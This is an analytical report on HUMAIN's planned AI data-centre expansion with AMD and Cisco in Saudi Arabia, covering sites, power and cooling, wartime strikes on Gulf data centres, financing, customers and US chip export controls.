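HUMAIN is building or planning data centres in Riyadh, in Dammam and at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast. The partners have not said which site houses the running cluster or which will house the 2027 phase. The newer sites will probably open too late for accelerators due in the second half of 2027, so the likely candidates are the two sites that HUMAIN started in 2025. The choice of site now also matters militarily, because Iran has attacked Amazon data centres in two neighbouring countries since March 2026.

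### Where HUMAIN is building

Tareq Amin expected HUMAIN's first two data centres to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). One is in Riyadh and the other in Dammam, on the Gulf coast.

In October 2026 HUMAIN invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre called Al-Saad, also in Riyadh, with an option to reach 200 MW. *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), in the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED, estimates the contract at $1 billion. Al-Saad may be the Riyadh site that Amin described in 2025, in which case it is far behind schedule, or it may be a second site in the city.

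At Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development, HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started building 100 MW of data centre capacity, due in 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes this as part of a 360 MW phase on a campus planned for 1.5 GW. DataVolt's original agreement with Neom, from February 2025, called for all 1.5 GW to be running by 2028. DataVolt now wants to shorten construction, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026).

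| Site | Planned capacity | Opening date | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, first site | Up to 100 MW initially | Planned for mid-2026 | Under construction in August 2025 |
| Dammam | Up to 100 MW initially | Planned for mid-2026 | Under construction in August 2025 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Unclear | Tender in October 2026 |
| Oxagon | 100 MW | 2028 | Construction started by September 2026 |
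| HUMAIN campus | 6 GW | Unclear | Infrastructure contract awarded by September 2026 |

The last row comes from MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor joined through "early contractor involvement", which normally means helping with the design before the parties settle the full scope and price. HUMAIN and Amazon also plan up to 50 MW by 2028 in the country's first "AI Zone", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

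No public account links the AMD systems to any of these sites. The first Riyadh and Dammam sites are the most likely locations for the running cluster because they were due to open shortly before the August announcement. But the cluster probably needs less than 30 MW, so HUMAIN could also have put it in rented space.

For the 2027 phase to start on time at a site HUMAIN has announced, most of it would have to go to the same two sites. Investors look for a data centre's first megawatts within 12 to 24 months of investing, according to *AI Data Centers ME* by the consultancy BCG. At that pace, if a contract for Al-Saad were signed in early 2027, the site would have its first capacity in 2028 or early 2029. The two older sites have at most 200 MW between them in their initial form, and HUMAIN also needs space for Nvidia's chips.

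### What 250 MW requires from the grid

A site of this size takes power from the high-voltage transmission network. Transformers in its substation lower the voltage, and engineers normally install at least one more than the load requires so that the computers keep running if one fails. With 100 MW transformers, a 250 MW site would need three in use and a fourth in reserve.

The grid connection can take longer than the building, because large transformers can take two years or more to arrive and new transmission lines need land and permits. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN signed loans in November 2026 that cover substations and grid connections, among other things. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an investment blog post, says these connections would support up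 to 1 GW of computing capacity and argues that Saudi Arabia lacks timely grid connections. Connections financed in November 2026 will do little for a 2027 opening unless HUMAIN had already ordered the equipment.

The pressure on the grid is also growing. Arab News puts HUMAIN's 2030 target at 3 GW, up from the 1.9 GW Hancock reported two months earlier.

At an average load of 80%, the yearly energy of a 250 MW site would be:

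250 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 1.75 million MWh, or 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Saudi power stations generate somewhat more than 400 TWh a year, so the site would add only roughly 0.4% to national demand, though that is a large load for a single connection point.

Natural gas and oil have long produced well over 90% of Saudi electricity. The government wants renewables to supply about half by 2030 and gas to replace most of the oil. A modern gas plant that turns 55% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 29 million cubic feet of gas a day to supply the site's average load of 200 MW.

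Solar panels could produce the same yearly energy, but not at night, when the computers would still need power. If the panels averaged 28% of their peak output, the site would need about 710 MW of them. It would also need about 2,800 MWh of batteries to run through a 14-hour night, or a grid with enough gas plants to take over at sunset.

Backup diesel generators would burn about 1.5 million litres of fuel a day to supply 250 MW. Few operators would store enough for weeks, so a site that lost its substation for a month would depend on constant deliveries.

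Under the tariffs that Saudi Arabia introduced in 2018, industrial users paid 0.18 riyals (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and large commercial users paid 0.30 riyals (8 cents). Using 1.75 TWh a year would cost about $84 million at the industrial rate or $140 million at the commercial rate. HUMAIN may have a different rate.

Cheap electricity gives HUMAIN only a modest advantage in renting out accelerators. One MI355X needs about 2.2 kW with its share of the site's overheads, so an hour of use costs about 11 cents in electricity at the industrial rate. Vultr's lowest rental price for the chip is $2.29 an hour. A competitor paying four cents more per kilowatt-hour would spend about 9 cents more per GPU-hour, or 4% of Vultr's price. Leaving accelerators idle costs far more than that, so a prompt and reliable power connection is more valuable than a low tariff.

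### Cooling in a desert summer

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled system the heat takes this route:

1. Coolant warms up as it passes the chips, by about 9°C in a Helios rack at full power.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs through the building.
3. Equipment outside releases the heat into the air, or into the sea at some coastal sites.

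The simplest outdoor cooling equipment is a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, which can cool water only to a few degrees above the air temperature. The MI355X accepts coolant at up to 43°C, so a dry cooler is enough on a 30°C night. On summer afternoons in Riyadh, the air often reaches 43 to 45°C. The dry cooler can then remove only part of the heat, and the operator must add a chiller, a refrigeration machine that uses electricity to move heat into hotter air.

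The alternative is a cooling tower, which cools water by evaporating some of it. In Riyadh's dry air, a tower can bring the water well below the air temperature, but it works less well in the humid air of Dammam and the Red Sea coast. Seawater at those coastal sites stays below 43°C even in summer and could cool the building's cooling loop directly, though it corrodes ordinary heat exchangers.

A closed loop with dry coolers and chillers consumes almost no water but needs more electricity. Suppose a chiller removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity, and has to handle all the heat on the hottest afternoon. A site limited to 250 MW could then divide its supply as follows:

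192 MW for computers + 48 MW for chillers + 10 MW for everything else = 250 MW

That is enough for about 780 Helios racks at full power. If evaporative cooling let the site reach the PUE of 1.12 in the Schneider Electric and AMD design, it could run about 907 racks, with 9,000 more accelerators. It would also evaporate around 8 million litres of water a day at full load.

Most of that water would probably come from desalination, which takes roughly 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre. Producing 8 million litres a day would take about 28 MWh, less than 1% of the site's daily electricity use. Pumping the water inland to Riyadh would take more electricity, but evaporative cooling would still need much less than chillers. Its main disadvantage is that the computers would depend on desalination plants and pipelines as well as the grid.

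Chillers also use the most electricity when Saudi households and offices are running their air conditioning, so the site's demand peaks at the same time as the country's. HUMAIN has published little about its choice of cooling system. For Oxagon, MEED mentions only "advanced cooling systems" and a plan to use renewable energy.

### Attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, objects hit a UAE data centre run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that around 60 services failed. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly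 struck two of its UAE sites and that another strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that banking and payments were among the services disrupted.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

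AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a failure in one should leave the others running. The Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Iran attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain again on 21 July.

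On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach.

Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, reports that by August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, one of them in Iran. On 5 December, bankingnews.gr's *Fierce revenge* (2026) reported that the Houthis, Yemen's Iran-aligned movement, had struck Saudi ports, refineries and Google sites. A single report from a small financial news site does not establish that a Saudi data centre was hit, but it is a reason not to assume that none has been.

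The UAE responded by reconsidering the design of its 5 GW AI campus. Reuters' sources expect the later phases to become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering underground data halls, and the likely changes include air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

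Insurers became more cautious too. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners need separate war cover. Its price in the Gulf rose to 20 times its earlier level, according to Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. In *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods also warns data-centre operators of new exclusions in their policies.

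### Whether spreading or hardening the sites would be enough

One argument against building in the Gulf is that a cheap drone can disable a hall full of expensive accelerators, and an attacker needs to get through only occasionally. American involvement increases the risk. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington exposed the region's data centres to attack by also using them for military purposes. HUMAIN's cluster is Saudi-run, but its chips and network are American, and Iran may not care who operates it. In October 2026, *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reported a warning that further American attacks could endanger data centres and undersea cables across the region.

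HUMAIN's foreign customers would lose service if their cable connection failed, even if every accelerator were intact. *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026), an opinion article in Arab News, argues that Gulf planners largely left such physical systems out of their geopolitical risk planning.

Supporters of building in the region reply that operators can limit the damage by spreading capacity. This suits inference much better than training. Copying a model to another site is cheap. Spare accelerators are expensive, and their cost depends on how many sites share the load. To keep 250 MW running after losing any one site, the venture would have to build:

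| Number of sites | Size of each | Total capacity | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 MW | 500 MW | 100% |
| 3 | 125 MW | 375 MW | 50% |
| 6 | 50 MW | 300 MW | 20% |

Six sites would need six grid connections, and the calculation assumes that an enemy disables only one site at a time. Bahrain's experience casts doubt on that assumption. Distance reduces the risk, but Dammam is only about 50 km from Bahrain's capital. Riyadh is farther inland, and Oxagon is on the opposite coast.

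Many AWS customers recovered by moving to other regions, but a "sovereign" customer, such as a Saudi ministry that must keep its records in the kingdom, cannot copy them to Europe. It needs a second Saudi site, preferably far from the first. HUMAIN has not announced whether its service on the AMD cluster includes one.

Philip Wray, an executive at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that owners can do little to protect data centers, which are essentially large warehouses, from bombs and drones. An underground hall would shield the accelerators, but dry coolers and cooling towers must be outdoors, and substations and power lines are usually exposed too. At full load, computers can overheat within minutes of losing their cooling. Thick concrete could therefore protect the hardware and its data, but damage to the cooling or power equipment could still interrupt the service.

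Keeping a site's location secret offers some protection from attack. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show where the UAE's main AI site was under construction, and Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which had not been public. The partners in the Saudi project have not disclosed where their running cluster is. They gave no reason, but they may want to protect it from attack. A 250 MW site with its own substation and rows of cooling equipment would be much harder to hide.

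The war has not stopped new projects. In September, AWS still planned to open its first Saudi region in December 2026, and HUMAIN told Bloomberg that its timetable was unchanged, according to Hancock. Spreading its computing across several sites would probably keep a single strike from ending HUMAIN's service, but sustained attacks on several sites or on the Saudi grid could still stop it for months.

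## Who pays for the capacity and who has agreed to use it

HUMAIN has secured much less money than the 2027 expansion is likely to cost, and it has named few customers for AMD-based capacity. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco became HUMAIN's second owner, and a state infrastructure fund signed its first two loans to HUMAIN. The joint venture has no published budget. Luma AI is the only customer HUMAIN has publicly linked to the venture's chips, and HUMAIN is one of Luma's investors.

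### HUMAIN's owners and lenders

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN about a year after the parties announced the deal (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 1 November 2026). PIF keeps the other 51%. Aramco is putting about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash into HUMAIN during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The cash alone would value the company at about $5.4 billion, and the assets raise that figure by an undisclosed amount.

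The cash goes to HUMAIN as a whole, so the venture with AMD and Cisco has to compete for it with HUMAIN's other data centres, its models and its investments in other companies. AMD and Cisco are also due to invest in the venture but have not said how much.

HUMAIN's lender is the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. In January 2026 the two announced a framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals ($1.2 billion) of financing for 250 MW of data-centre capacity. Its terms were non-binding, as CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) notes. On 8 November they signed two loans worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), or 56% of the framework:

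| Loan | Maximum | Capacity it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their installation | $293 million | About 25 MW of computing equipment |
| Substations, power lines and grid connections | $373 million | Up to 1 GW of future computing equipment |

Both amounts are maximums. Nexithon Technologies points out that HUMAIN and Infra have not disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much HUMAIN has borrowed so far. They have not named the brand of GPU either. HUMAIN planned to start installing new Nvidia chips in the same quarter, so the first loan may well pay for those.

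No published account equates the framework's 250 MW with the 250 MW that the joint venture plans for 2027. HUMAIN has at least one other 250 MW project, with the Saudi firm Al Moammar Information Systems. It wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a fund that would help pay for it, according to الاقتصادية's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), a Bloomberg story in a Saudi business newspaper. That project could eventually grow to 1 GW, which also matches the joint venture's plans, but the article mentions neither AMD nor Cisco. The fund would combine debt and equity. In early September its manager, BSF Capital, still needed the Saudi market regulator's approval, which can take two to three months, before approaching investors.

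### The planned share sale

HUMAIN also wants to sell shares to the public. Tareq Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he began hiring a team to prepare for it. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) reports that PIF has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money because the fund faces a cash squeeze and falling returns. Arab News reported in September that HUMAIN had not set a definite timetable or a size for the sale.

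In *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026), Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal says a listing would bring in permanent capital and make HUMAIN's borrowing cheaper, because lenders could rely on audited public accounts. He is concerned that investors in a 2029 listing would be buying into a company that is still building and has most of its spending ahead of it.

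A sale that late could not pay for the equipment due in 2027, but it could help fund the last part of the planned gigawatt if HUMAIN can finance the first part without it. The prospectus would also have to describe HUMAIN's main customers and its stake in the venture, neither of which it has to disclose now.

### What a megawatt costs

In May 2025, AMD and HUMAIN planned to invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW of capacity. That is at most $20 million per megawatt, or $5 billion for 250 MW. The January loan framework comes to $4.8 million per megawatt. Several Saudi deals in 2026 help explain the difference, because each covers a different part of the cost.

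| Deal or plan | Amount | Capacity | Per megawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra framework | Up to $1.2 billion | 250 MW | $4.8 million | Loans for part of the cost |
| Al Moammar contract | $2.3 billion | 250 MW | $9.4 million | Data centres |
| Al-Saad site in Riyadh | $1 billion (estimate) | 100 MW | $10 million | Design, equipment and construction of the site |
| Infra's GPU loan | Up to $293 million | About 25 MW | $11.7 million | GPUs and their installation |
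| AMD–HUMAIN plan of 2025 | Up to $10 billion | 500 MW | $20 million | No breakdown published |

A Saudi data centre appears to cost about $10 million per megawatt without accelerators, based on Nexithon Technologies' value for the Al Moammar contract and MEED's estimate for Al-Saad. Adding the GPU loan brings the total to about $22 million per megawatt, close to the figure from May 2025.

That total is probably too low, because a lender rarely lends the full price of equipment that loses value quickly. If the loan covers 70% of their cost, the GPUs cost almost $17 million per megawatt. The total is then about $27 million per megawatt, or $6.7 billion for 250 MW.

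Estimates from outside Saudi Arabia are even higher. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that rate, 250 MW would cost $12.5 billion to $15 billion. Huang's estimate is based on Nvidia's prices, and AMD generally charges less. It also includes $15 million to $25 million per megawatt for everything else, well above the Saudi construction contracts. The venture's costs could therefore be much lower than his estimate, although memory has become more expensive since he gave it.

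| Cost estimate for 250 MW | Total | Share that $1.2 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of May 2025 | $5 billion | 24% |
| Saudi deals of 2026, with a 70% GPU loan | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Huang's estimate | $12.5–15 billion | 8–10% |

Even if all the money under the framework went to the venture, the partners would need another $3.8 billion to $13.8 billion. The May 2025 figure could be right if AMD and HUMAIN meant only their own investment and expected to borrow the rest.

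The framework is also too small to buy the chips for 250 MW. At the amount borrowed per megawatt in the November GPU loan, those chips would require $2.9 billion of borrowing, more than twice the framework's maximum. Infra could pay for chips at a few sites or for buildings and power at more sites.

### How much rent the owners need

Published rental prices give a rough idea of what the capacity could earn. Vultr's lowest price for an MI355X is $2.29 per hour, and SemiAnalysis assumes that each chip needs 2.09 kW with its overheads. A megawatt of these chips would then bring in at most:

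(1,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW) × $2.29 × 8,760 hours ≈ $9.6 million a year

Electricity would take about $0.4 million of this at the Saudi industrial tariff. If customers rented every chip all year, the rent would repay $20 million per megawatt in a little over two years and $27 million in about three, before staff, repairs and interest. With half the chips idle, repayment would take more than twice as long. AMD plans new generations of accelerators in 2027 and 2028, so the rent for a chip installed in 2027 will probably fall well within five or six years.

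The calculation is only a guide to the 2027 phase, since the MI400 Series will have different prices and power needs. But it explains why lenders ask about customers before construction starts. Infra's published rules require a project to have at least 50% of its capacity under contract or in advanced negotiation when the financing closes. Nexithon Technologies argues that HUMAIN's credit currently depends more on its wealthy shareholders than on its customers' contracts. A state owner can keep a half-empty data centre open for years, but AMD and Cisco would bear part of the venture's losses.

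### Customers and partners

HUMAIN's agreements range from a reported customer contract for capacity to partnerships in which nobody has yet promised to buy any.

| Customer or use | Capacity | What the parties have agreed | Chips | HUMAIN's money in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | 100 MW | A contract, according to Amin; terms unpublished | MI450, under the November 2025 plan | Yes |
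| Cohere | At least 50 MW | HUMAIN will reserve it; price unpublished | Not named | Not known |
| Unnamed American customer | 50 MW | Terms unpublished | Nvidia | Not known |
| Mistral | None announced | Supply of AI models | Not named | Not known |
| "AI in a Box" | None announced | A product on sale | AMD | Depends on the buyer |
| HUMAIN's own models | Not disclosed | Internal use | Not named | HUMAIN is the user |
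| Aramco | Not disclosed | Expected use | Not named | No, Aramco owns 49% of HUMAIN |

Luma has the closest connection with the venture. Amin said in November 2025 that the company had contracted for all 100 MW of the first phase. In the same week, Luma announced that it had raised $900 million in a round that HUMAIN led and AMD's venture-capital arm joined, so the operator and the chip supplier were helping to fund their own customer.

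At the MI355X rate, 100 MW would cost Luma about $960 million a year, more than the entire funding round. HUMAIN may have offered a much lower price, but a contract for several years would still depend on Luma earning or raising a lot more money. The partners have not mentioned Luma's order since they stopped mentioning the 100 MW phase.

Amin says HUMAIN will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom, as Hancock reports. He also expects to launch a venture-capital fund of $10 billion or more, possibly by the end of 2026. The fund would be at least twice the cost of the 2027 phase under the May 2025 terms.

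Deals in which a computing provider invests in its own customers are common in the AI industry and can make sense for both sides. A young company gets computing power it would have had to buy anyway, and HUMAIN gets a customer and shares that may rise in value. If the company fails, HUMAIN loses both. These deals also make demand harder for outsiders to judge. If HUMAIN invests $100 million in a company that spends $60 million of it renting HUMAIN's accelerators, HUMAIN records $60 million of revenue even though the money came from HUMAIN itself.

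Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, made its agreement with HUMAIN during Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Saudi Arabia in July 2026. HUMAIN is to reserve at least 50 MW for Cohere and may add more over the next five years if demand grows, according to الاقتصادية's *هيوماين" السعودية و"كوهير" الكندية تتعاونان لبناء بنية تحتية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that the capacity is for Cohere's next generation of models, and Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* reports that it should go live by the fourth quarter of 2027.

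The date fits the joint venture's schedule, and 50 MW would fill a fifth of the 2027 phase. But the companies have not publicly tied the agreement to the venture or to AMD's chips. AMD and Nvidia have both invested in Cohere, so the choice of chips can't be inferred from its shareholders.

It is also unclear what Cohere has to pay if it leaves the capacity unused. Cohere's contract with another cloud company, Boost Run, is much more specific. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* (2026) reports a five-year term, which averages about $105 million a year. The 50 MW from HUMAIN would cost about $480 million a year at the MI355X rate. Unless HUMAIN's price is far below that rate, Cohere either expects to grow very quickly or has made something closer to a reservation than an order.

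HUMAIN's agreements with other model developers are weaker evidence of demand. ServerNews' *К 2030 году AMD, Cisco и Humain развернут в в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) lists the French company Mistral among the model suppliers for the AMD and Cisco platform. Saudi customers who use those models will need accelerators, but supplying models does not commit Mistral to renting any. HUMAIN will also host models from the American company Reflection AI, but according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026), the two are still only exploring a purchase of computing capacity.

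"AI in a Box", the packaged system for companies new to AI, uses AMD's chips. HUMAIN and AMD are aiming it at industries such as oil and gas, finance and manufacturing, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). It lets companies start using AI without paying for a large data centre, so even good sales might use little of such a centre's capacity.

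HUMAIN can also use accelerators for its own chatbot and business software. It planned to make an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters available in Saudi Arabia in December 2026 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). In the four-bit MXFP4 format, the parameters would take up about 1,600 GB and fit on six MI355X chips. A hundred copies, each on its own eight-chip server, would need 800 chips, or 6% of the 13,000 that Amin mentioned for 2026. HUMAIN would therefore need many users to keep the running cluster busy, even with a model this large.

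Aramco could become the most reliable of these customers. It plans to use HUMAIN's infrastructure across its industrial operations, and it can pay from its oil income. By Aramco's own calculation, its technology, much of it AI, has produced $11.3 billion in value since 2023. As a 49% owner of HUMAIN, Aramco also has a reason to send it work that might otherwise go elsewhere, but it hasn't published a minimum purchase commitment.

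### The venture's share of HUMAIN's plans

If the joint venture reaches its full 1 GW, it would supply a third of the 3 GW that HUMAIN wants by 2030. Those 3 GW would cost $60 billion at $20 million per megawatt, or $150 billion to $180 billion by Huang's estimate. Aramco's cash and the maximum from both November loans total $3.3 billion, less than 6% of the $60 billion.

AMD is the largest of HUMAIN's chip suppliers by planned capacity, though most of the plans are for maximum amounts:

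| Plan | Maximum capacity | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | 1,000 MW | AMD |
| Nvidia projects, including one for xAI | 500 MW | Nvidia |
| Nvidia expansion of October 2026 | 84 MW | Nvidia |
| Amazon's 150,000 accelerators | About 470 MW | Nvidia and Amazon |
| Qualcomm project | 200 MW | Qualcomm |
| Total | About 2,250 MW | |

HUMAIN and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500 MW data centre with Nvidia chips in November 2025. The table includes it in HUMAIN's earlier plan for 500 MW with Nvidia, but the two may be separate, in which case the total is about 2,750 MW. The figure for Amazon is an estimate based on about 3.1 kW per GPU, the rate in the October expansion (84 MW for 27,000 GPUs). Amazon and HUMAIN have announced only up to 50 MW by 2028 for their first AI Zone, so most of the Amazon accelerators would have to come later.

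These plans leave several hundred megawatts of the 3 GW without a named chip supplier, and AMD or a competitor could still supply those chips. The total excludes HUMAIN's projects with Al Moammar, DataVolt and other builders because they may house chips already counted in the table.

Nvidia's October expansion is smaller than the venture's 2027 phase but further along. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that HUMAIN planned to install Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips from the fourth quarter of 2026 and its Vera Rubin systems in 2027. The National reported that HUMAIN has assigned 50 MW to an American customer, about 60% of the 84 MW. AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN have not announced how much of the venture's 250 MW is assigned to customers.

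### How strong the demand is

The partners attributed their 2027 expansion to "strong customer demand", and several agreements support that claim for HUMAIN as a whole. Cohere and the American customer account for at least 100 MW. The cloud company Nebius may take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW at Oxagon from the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. Together AI, another cloud company, formed a partnership with HUMAIN on the day of the AMD announcement, according to La Provincia Unica TV's *Together AI e HUMAIN formano una partnership strategica per accelerare l'infrastruttura IA* (2026). Interest from cloud companies is a good sign because they know the market well, but they still have to find users for the capacity they rent.

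There is less evidence for the venture. Infra's 50% rule is a reasonable test, whether or not Infra ever lends to the venture. Applied to 250 MW, it sets the threshold at 125 MW.

| Customers who use the venture's 2027 phase | Capacity | Share of 250 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Luma nor Cohere | 0 MW | 0% |
| Cohere only | 50 MW | 20% |
| Luma only | 100 MW | 40% |
| Both | 150 MW | 60% |

Based on public information, the venture passes Infra's rule only if Luma's order still stands and Cohere's capacity uses AMD chips. In that case, two thirds of the committed capacity would belong to a company that HUMAIN helps to finance. The partners may have unannounced contracts, and customers in advanced negotiations would also count under the rule. HUMAIN can still sign more customers, though the first new capacity could come online as early as July 2027.

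The running cluster already serves customers. If all 13,000 chips were installed and fully rented at Vultr's lowest rate, they would earn about $260 million a year. HUMAIN has not published the cluster's revenue or the share of its chips in use. Either figure would show whether customers are choosing AMD chips when Nvidia chips are available in the same country.

Hancock also thinks HUMAIN may struggle to find customers as it expands. The Saudi market is small relative to 3 GW of capacity, and most of the companies that have shown interest in large amounts of capacity are foreign. HUMAIN therefore needs American export rules that let it both buy the chips and serve these foreign companies.

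## American export licences for the chips

AMD needs permission from the US Commerce Department to ship its accelerators to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the department authorised HUMAIN to buy chips equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The 13,000 AMD GPUs that Tareq Amin mentioned for 2026 would probably fit within that limit, but the full 2027 phase would far exceed it. Since 19 November 2026, HUMAIN has also needed a licence to rent more than about 200 MI355X chips to Chinese companies.

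### How the US decides which chips to control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, set the current performance limits in October 2023, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits makes chips with different number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Exporters use the speed without sparsity. If a chip supports several formats, they use the highest result.

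| Format on the MI355X | Bits | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 2,517 | 40,300 |
| FP8 | 8 | 5,033 | 40,300 |
| MXFP6 | 6 | 10,066 | 60,400 |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 10,066 | 40,300 |

The MI355X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,400 because its six-bit arithmetic is unusually fast. The export control starts at 4,800, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above that limit, and the MI355X exceeds it more than twelvefold.

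A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. This makes it harder to get around the main limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

TSMC makes AMD's most advanced chiplets in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Whether such a chip needs a licence depends on its destination and buyer. BIS places Saudi Arabia in country group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The 2023 rules required licences for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

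### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration replaced this list of destinations with a worldwide licensing system, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also controlled the parameters of some advanced closed AI models. Close allies kept fairly free access to chips, while most other countries, including Saudi Arabia, each received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is about 13,080 MI355X chips, so Amin's 13,000 would have used nearly all of the Saudi quota.

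A company could get its own allocation by becoming a "validated end user", a status BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024. Approved sites could receive chips without a separate licence for each export, but the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). According to BIS guidance on the diffusion rule, a validated company's chips would no longer count against the national quota.

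The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the system, arguing in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that it covered many mainstream products regardless of their use and risked undermining American leadership.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to comply. AMD and HUMAIN announced their 500 MW agreement the same day. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.09 kW per chip, 500 MW would power about 239,000 MI355X chips. Their combined total processing performance would be roughly 18 times the Saudi quota under the rule, so the plan made little sense under it unless HUMAIN obtained special status.

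The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concludes that BIS had suspended enforcement only of destination-based controls, and only for deals that involved no companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Commerce Department evidently still expected exporters to have a licence, since it granted HUMAIN a formal approval during this period, although a literal reading of the suspension could mean that AMD was free to ship to a Saudi company without one.

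### The authorisation of November 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 received approvals to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the 35,000 figure applies to each company.

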